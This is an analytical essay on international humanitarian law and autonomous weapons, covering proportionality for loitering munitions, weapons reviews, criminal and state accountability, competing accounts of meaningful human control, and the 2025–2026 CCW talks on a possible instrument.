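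Suppose the enemy moves its radars among 12 sites in the town, one of them beside a clinic. On the ICRC's view, the crew must be satisfied at launch that a strike at any of the 12 would be lawful at any time in the next six hours. Distinction is easier to satisfy than proportionality, because a radar is a military objective by nature. Proportionality is hard to judge because the crew does not know which radar will transmit or who will be near it. A town is seldom empty, and even an area that is empty at launch has only a 5 per cent chance of still being empty after six hours, at the illustrative arrival rate used earlier for loitering weapons.

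This figure shows how little the crew knows about the harm it must assess. It does not show that the launch is illegal, because an attack can be lawful with civilians nearby. The crew could exclude the site beside the clinic, limit the search to ten minutes at a time, or require the munition to send back pictures before it dives. If an officer sees children near the radar in those pictures, the officer must do everything feasible to call off the attack. The crew chose the six-hour search, so it cannot blame the enemy for the resulting uncertainty.

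If the munition targets trucks instead, distinction becomes difficult as well. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, but not after it returns to its normal route. The ICRC would consider the launch an indiscriminate attack if the crew could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. It also wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, but it describes this proposal as additional to existing law, so targeting trucks is not automatically unlawful today.

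Someone who shares Jensen's view could reply that the munition has newer information than the crew. If its software could reliably recognise people near the radar and abandon the attack, a last-moment check might protect them better than an officer's judgement from five hours earlier. That is a good reason to install such a check, but it does not solve the proportionality problem, and an officer with a working link would have the new information too.

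The Lieber Institute's account suggests that American policy would also distinguish between the cases, since a counter-drone defence under heavy threat may need less human input than a loitering munition in a complex urban area. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that context and limits on use usually matter more than the system itself. A munition that spends six hours searching for warships in empty sea may be easier to justify than a gun that guards a busy airport for six minutes.

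### What a weapons review can catch

Article 36 requires states to review a weapon while they are studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it, to determine whether its normal or expected use would break the law. A reviewer might find the radar-hunting munition lawful over open sea and in deserts but not over towns, unless an operator can cancel each strike.

The ICRC argues that reviewers cannot reach such an answer for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot understand, predict and explain. A weapon that keeps learning after activation may later behave in ways that no trial covered, so successful trials are not enough.

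A state must also review a weapon again if a modification changes its function or effects. If engineers alter the target-recognition software every four weeks, lawyers face about 13 reviews a year. They could save time by approving a range of changes in advance, but they would need new tests to know whether each retrained version stays within that range.

States conduct these reviews themselves and usually keep the results secret. The Lieber Institute traces the American requirement to Pentagon directives. The Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that no statute imposes, so in theory it might be able to shorten or skip a review. That would put the weapon into service sooner, but attacks with it would still have to comply with the law of war.

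### Who answers for an unlawful strike

International humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Some states think new rules are needed to close what they see as gaps in accountability, according to Robert in den Bosch, chair of the CCW expert group (Reuters, 2026). The difficulty is that an autonomous weapon can kill civilians in a strike that nobody intended or expected. The absence of legal duties for machines is not itself a gap, since artillery has none either.

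| Who | Possible basis for responsibility | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Activated the weapon intending to hit civilians, or knowing that it would | Knowledge of what the weapon would select |
| Commander | Ordered an unlawful attack, or failed to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime | Knowledge of the weapon's faults, or a subordinate who committed a crime |
| Developer | Knowingly helped someone commit a crime | Knowledge of an attack that may take place years later |
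| State | Its armed forces broke the law | A court with the power to hear the case |

Carelessness is often not enough for a war crime. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have generally held that awareness of a mere risk is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. An operator who ignored a known fault might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the Court's.

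Launching many weapons complicates the question of what a commander knew. Suppose each weapon has a 2 per cent chance of striking a civilian vehicle. An operator who launches one can honestly expect it not to hit such a vehicle, but a commander who orders a thousand launches should expect about 20 such strikes, and the chance of none is practically zero. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knowingly launched indiscriminate attacks, even though expecting mistakes is not the same as aiming at civilians. That argument would depend on records showing that the commander had seen the 2 per cent figure.

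Commanders can also be responsible for crimes that they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing. This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot commit a crime. If the operator lacked the necessary intent, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Prosecutors would then have to base the case on the commander's own decision to use the weapon.

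Developers are further from the attack. A developer who hides a dangerous fault from the military may bear some responsibility, but a programmer who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to be a war criminal. Suing them is also difficult. Since 1988 the US Supreme Court has shielded military contractors from many claims over design faults if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

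Critics and the American government draw different conclusions from these difficulties. Rights groups cited in Reuters' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* think that fatal errors by AI-driven systems would be harder to punish. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. American diplomats reply that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapons. Liang reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

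Saying that people remain responsible does not identify who is responsible, or supply the knowledge that a criminal court would need. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to serve as an "accountability attractor", someone in a position to bear responsibility for what the weapon does. This can work for an officer who chose the area, knew the weapon's weaknesses and could have refused to use it. It would be unfair to an operator with a single screen and eight seconds to decide, who might take the blame for decisions made by planners and engineers.

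In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation, without proof that a particular soldier committed a crime. In practice, few courts can hear such claims. In 1996, eight years after USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but did not admit legal liability.

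The same distinction between a state's responsibility and an individual's guilt could apply to the strike on the school in Minab. If the preliminary American inquiry is right that outdated target data caused the strike, the officers who approved it may have believed they were attacking a military compound. That belief would make it hard to convict them of deliberately attacking civilians, but it would not show that the force had done everything feasible to verify a fixed target that had been in its records for years.

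## Meaningful human control

Campaigners for meaningful human control want people to have enough influence before a strike to prevent an unlawful one, whereas trials and compensation come afterward. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, began arguing for this in 2013. It proposed a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over each individual attack, so an army could not comply with only general supervision of a weapon.

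Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate. They think states preferred the idea to a ban partly because anyone can understand it without technical knowledge, and partly because its "constructive ambiguity" lets governments with different aims support the same words. It also lets diplomats avoid arguing over which weapons count as autonomous, a question to which Britain and the United States gave incompatible answers. In November 2019 CCW members endorsed the principle that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained", but according to Amoroso and Tamburrini the consensus goes no further.

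### Four accounts of control and one naval gun

Leaving the term "meaningful human control" ambiguous helps a campaign gather support, but a crew needs to know whether its own weapon meets the standard. The Phalanx, a warship gun, is a good test case. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless a sailor orders it to hold fire.

Sharkey distinguishes five levels of control by what the person does. Ideally, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack. Choosing from a machine's list is acceptable if the person really deliberates. Sharkey rejects systems in which the person only approves the machine's choice, because people tend to accept what a machine suggests. He also rejects those in which the person can only veto the choice, because a short deadline makes that tendency worse. Phalanx in automatic mode is at the veto level, so it does not meet his standard, although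 he treats automatic defences against incoming munitions as a separate class.

An inspector could apply this scale fairly easily by checking what happens when the operator does nothing. But the scale ranks the person's role, not their knowledge. An officer who deliberated for an hour over the Minab file would have been at the top level and might still have approved a strike on a school.

The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre emphasise knowledge in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), which sets three conditions. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the attack is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must have done their work well enough for people to control the weapon effectively. Nobody has to approve each shot, so a captain who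 switches on Phalanx with good information about nearby aircraft meets the conditions. The captain of USS Gettysburg would not have met them by using Phalanx in the same mode, because the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was broken and the watch team did not know it.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a decision by the operator. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

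Phalanx tracks the reason to stop objects that are about to hit the ship well, but not the reason to spare friendly pilots, because it has no equipment for telling friend from foe. The crew makes up for this by keeping aircraft off threatening courses, so the gun and crew together can meet the tracking condition even though the gun alone would not. The tracing condition is met if the captain understands this weakness. This account explains why a person with a stop button may have no real control, but an inspector would find it hard to apply, because someone has to list the reasons a system should track and then test it in situations where they conflict.

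Amoroso and Tamburrini build on Sharkey's scale but let the required level of control vary with the weapon and its use. They want people to keep three roles in every case. The fail-safe actor stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, the accountability attractor is in a position to bear responsibility, and the moral agency enactor ensures that a moral agent makes decisions about human life. They would require a high level of control by default and allow a lower level only if states agree internationally that it still keeps people in all three roles for a particular weapon and use.

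Phalanx would probably get such an exception, because the sailor can stop it, the captain authorised it, and its intended target has nobody on board. Until states agreed to the exception, however, using the automatic mode would break the rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini chose this cautious default because they think nobody can yet predict well how autonomous weapons behave in a complicated setting. But it also means one state could keep a useful defence off the list by withholding its consent.

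| Account | Phalanx in automatic mode | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | Fails, unless defences against munitions are a separate class | Whether a person chooses the target |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes with a well-informed captain and a trained crew | What people know when they switch it on |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes while the crew keeps friendly aircraft away | Whether gun and crew together respond to the right reasons |
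| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails until states agree on an exception | An international list of weapons and uses |

The accounts differ much less if the gun is ashore and fires at people who approach a fence. Sharkey's scale still rules it out. An officer who switched it on in the evening could not know who would come to the fence at night, so its use would also fail the conditions on information. The gun would respond to movement and body heat, neither of which is a reason to kill anyone. No moral agent would decide about the person at the fence, which makes an exception under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule very unlikely.

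### The objection from speed

A human check that takes ten seconds is useless against a missile that leaves the crew eight seconds to respond. Outside air defence, too, a force that waits for approval loses part of the advantage it bought the machine for. This objection is strongest against Sharkey's scale, because only the levels with a slow human step count as acceptable control.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and so keeps armed forces from gaining the advantages of AI. They expect the human role to move from control to command as robots become more capable. They propose to model that role on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army of some 150 years ago and is now NATO's command philosophy.

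Under mission command, a leader sets out the purpose of an operation, the end state and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the details. The leader also assigns roles, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress. A commander might order a group of drones to keep enemy trucks from crossing a bridge before dawn, accept the loss of half the drones, and forbid any strike within 200 m of a nearby village. The drones would choose which trucks to hit and when.

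Under the proposal, the commander is clearly responsible. Australian doctrine, on which Hepworth and colleagues draw, gives commanders responsibility, authority and accountability, and they keep all three when they delegate a task. It also describes how officers already work with people they cannot watch.

But mission command works between people because a subordinate understands more than the order contains. A lieutenant who sees that the trucks at the bridge are full of refugees knows that the commander would not want them hit, even if the order never mentioned refugees. A drone can make only the distinctions its designers gave it. Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this. In reviewing the principles of mission command, such as trust, shared understanding and initiative, they mark several as both applicable and not applicable to machines, depending on the context.

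Their criticism of meaningful human control is also too sweeping. Neither Horowitz and Scharre nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each shot, so a commander could satisfy either account with a well-understood machine and a careful order. The difference between a careful order and a careless one lies largely in the rules and constraints, which can be described without the vocabulary of command.

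### Limits set before launch

A weapon that fires within a second can still be bound by limits a person set an hour earlier. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, lists four such limits: the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself. Each limit eases a different pressure to remove people, but each also has a drawback.

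| Limit | Pressure it relieves | What the force gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Reaction time: a gun that may fire only at missiles can do so at once | Lawful targets that are not on the list |
| Area | Jamming: a crew can study a small area before launch, and the drone can finish there without a radio link | Targets that move out of the area |
| Duration | Endurance: the launch decision stays recent without anyone watching a screen for hours | Part of the search time it paid for |
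| Number of engagements | Rivalry: two swarms cannot keep answering each other without a person | Continuous fire against a large raid |

Limiting the type of target also makes testing more practical. Ukrainian developers have described drones that recognise 64 types of military object. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent for each type, testers would need 300 trials of each without a failure, or 19,200 in all. A drone limited to three types would need 900. The ICRC (2026) would go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. This would remove the hardest identification problem, but it would also stop a force from using such weapons against infantry.

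In the illustrative model used earlier for loitering weapons, the chance that no civilian enters the search area within an hour is 61 per cent. If the crew searches only a quarter of the area, and arrivals are spread evenly, the chance rises to 88 per cent. Searching the whole area for only 15 minutes has the same effect. A commander can therefore search a small area for a long time or a large one briefly, depending on what the enemy is likely to do.

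A cap on engagements is the only one of the four that limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake. It can also interrupt an exchange between machines. In the earlier example of escalation, attacks grow by 10 per cent a second and reach 300 times their original size after a minute. If each side could answer only five times before a person had to renew its permission, the exchange would stop after ten seconds, with attacks at about 2.6 times their original size. But the cap has to apply to the whole force, because a thousand drones with the same software fault can still make a thousand wrong attacks if each is limited to one.

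All four limits are worthless if they are wide enough. A commander could set them as "vehicles", "the eastern front", "nine hours" and "until the ammunition runs out", and a force that rewards hits per launch gives commanders a reason to do so. The December draft partly guards against this by tying the limits to the purpose of letting the people responsible adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. It would also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and require either a way to deactivate it in time or a mechanism for disabling itself, which a drone that has lost its radio link would need.

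The limits also do not help with the pace of target selection, because they constrain what a weapon does after launch. A staff that approves 1,000 targets a day makes its mistakes before then. The school in Minab was a single fixed building that people had put on a list, so a strike on it could have met all four limits.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". In a 2018 paper for the CCW, American diplomats explained that they prefer "judgment" because an operator might control every function of a weapon but approve its recommendations by reflex, and so exercise hardly any judgment.

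The experiments on supervisors support this point. The reverse is also possible, since a captain can judge carefully when to switch on an automatic gun but have little control over it a minute later. The American standard allows this. Phalanx would easily meet the standard, and a loitering munition might too, if its crew had thought carefully enough about where to send it.

The directive also contains versions of two of the four limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. The directive sets no maximum period or area, and no general cap on the number of engagements.

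The "appropriate" level of human judgment can reasonably differ between a missile that will arrive in 13 seconds and a truck that will stay parked for an hour. But an outsider can hardly ever show that a level was inappropriate. The Pentagon could keep the flexible standard and make it easier to check by publishing what it considers appropriate for each class of weapon, such as a named officer's approval of every strike on a vehicle in a town.

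The standard itself is now uncertain. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to replace the directive. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can read only the 2023 version. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so lawmakers should learn of a new version even if the public does not. The Pentagon could keep the phrase about human judgement and still change the directive substantially by shortening the tests or exempting more weapons from senior review.

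Congress could make the standard harder to change by putting it in a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, which is closer to control than to judgement. The effect would depend largely on how the Pentagon applied this to a jammed drone. If operators must be able to stop a weapon at every moment, it would be illegal for a drone to finish its attack after losing its link, which is the main thing forces want onboard guidance for. If operators only need to have been able to stop the drone before the link failed, the rule would change little.

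The House draft would cover decision-support software, which the directive leaves out. It calls only for guidelines, but it comes closest of the proposals to addressing the problem of tempo. Neither draft is law yet. Senator Gallego's letter to the Defense Secretary on the rewrite is not binding, but his questions about testing and operators' judgement are the right ones to ask about a new text.

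### Three years of drafting in Geneva

American diplomats were negotiating over human control in Geneva the same week their own government's deadline expired. The expert group was finishing a task that the CCW's members had set in 2023, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. Because this wording left the instrument's nature open, states could work on the same document whether or not they wanted a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text" from 2024 onwards.

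Support for turning the draft text into a treaty grew. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". By September 2026 more than 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project. But the document the experts were trying to agree on was non-binding, as Reuters noted in March.

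The December 2025 draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that had replaced "meaningful human control" in the talks. At the September 2025 session, Pakistan had explained judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It had explained control as being able to act on that judgement by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target or method. Setting a weapon's area, duration and targets in advance also counts as control. On this reading, a person who can only assess an attack, or only launch it, does not meet the requirement.

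The dispute in the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, was partly about word order. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, reports that some delegations wanted "control and human judgement" instead of "human judgement and control". Portugal and Pakistan were among those that objected, because "human" would no longer apply to "control", and a machine might exercise control by itself. The magazine reports that the United States and others got "human control" removed.

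It also compares the adopted report with the chair's June draft and finds that many other clauses were dropped, including those covering most of the limits and checks that make human control meaningful.

| In the June draft, but not in the adopted report | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works | Give investigators a way to find out what went wrong |
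| No use if the attack's effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Rule out launches whose results the crew cannot foresee |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Stop unlawful weapons before they reach a crew |
| No substantial change to targets or mission parameters without human action or approval | Keep the limits that a person set |
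| A review after changes to how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets | Catch faults in retrained software |
| A limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Limit repeated mistakes |

Russia, India and Israel justified the deletions by saying it was unclear what words such as "explainability" and "traceability" meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham then defined the terms and pointed out that engineers already use them. Turkey objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability of a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it wanted predictable systems, not absolutely predictable ones. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks.

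On the clause about effects, Israel argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm using the available information, but does not require a weapon's effects to be foreseen for its use to be lawful. The United States thought the clause duplicated another that already required lawful use. Austria was baffled, since the clause had long been in the draft without objection and reflected existing law.

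Israel is right that the law does not expect attackers to foresee everything, but the clause would not have raised the standard, because it applied only where the effects could not be anticipated and limited "as required by IHL". If it repeated existing law, as the American delegation thought, keeping it would have added no obligations. Deleting it lets a government argue later that states considered the rule and rejected it. Before the session, the ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep this clause and the requirements on predictability and explanation, because together they put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practical terms.

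The adopted report still goes further than earlier ones. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because states agreed for the first time on a set of elements for an instrument, including a description of the weapons. Paragraph 25 covers any set of weapons and other components "operating together" that is "capable" of finding, choosing and fatally attacking a target without intervention by a human operator.

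Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording did not cover the station. The new wording makes it less clear what belongs to the weapon, especially in a network where different sensors and programs contribute to each attack, so states might have to review equipment that people don't usually think of as a weapon.

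The word "capable" matters at least as much. Read literally, it covers a drone that could attack by itself even if its operator approves every strike, as Anduril says Altius operators do. This reading would suit states that worry someone could switch off the approval requirement in seconds. It would also put many existing weapons under any future rules, which gives their owners another reason to keep those rules weak.

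Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The CCW's Review Conference in November was to decide whether to negotiate.

### The November conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, a clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

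The United States preferred voluntary norms. Jurist reports that Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Because the CCW decides by consensus, either country could block the proposal. Russia had already held up the agenda on the first day.

Løvold describes how the text was weakened on the last night. The majority first offered a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed sure what that was. This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate"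 and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The expert group has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide only at the end of that period whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might focus on what it lacks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, defended the compromise as the most that consensus allowed. The ICRC regretted the compromise and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human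 control.

The Swiss are probably right about what was possible in those talks. For the same reason, two more years may produce little, since both countries keep their veto over the content and the legal form. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now look elsewhere. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 both came from talks outside the CCW, though the United States and Russia joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could settle what control means for its members and might put some pressure on other states, but a force that automates because it fears Russia or the United States would still have that reason to automate.

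### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

An understanding between the United States and China would bear more directly on rivalry. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was more general, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

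Two years earlier, the same governments had made a narrower and firmer commitment. After President Biden met Xi in November 2024, both sides wrote in their accounts of the meeting that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is fairly easy to understand because it covers a single decision, even if neither side can inspect the other's procedures.

Bessent's version is much broader and less precise. A captain who switches on Phalanx, an officer with four seconds to veto a strike, and an analyst who approves the top entry on a ranked list are all involved in military decisions. If the two leaders did agree on those words, each government can keep nearly all its present practices and plans, and without a written text neither can show that the other has broken its promise.
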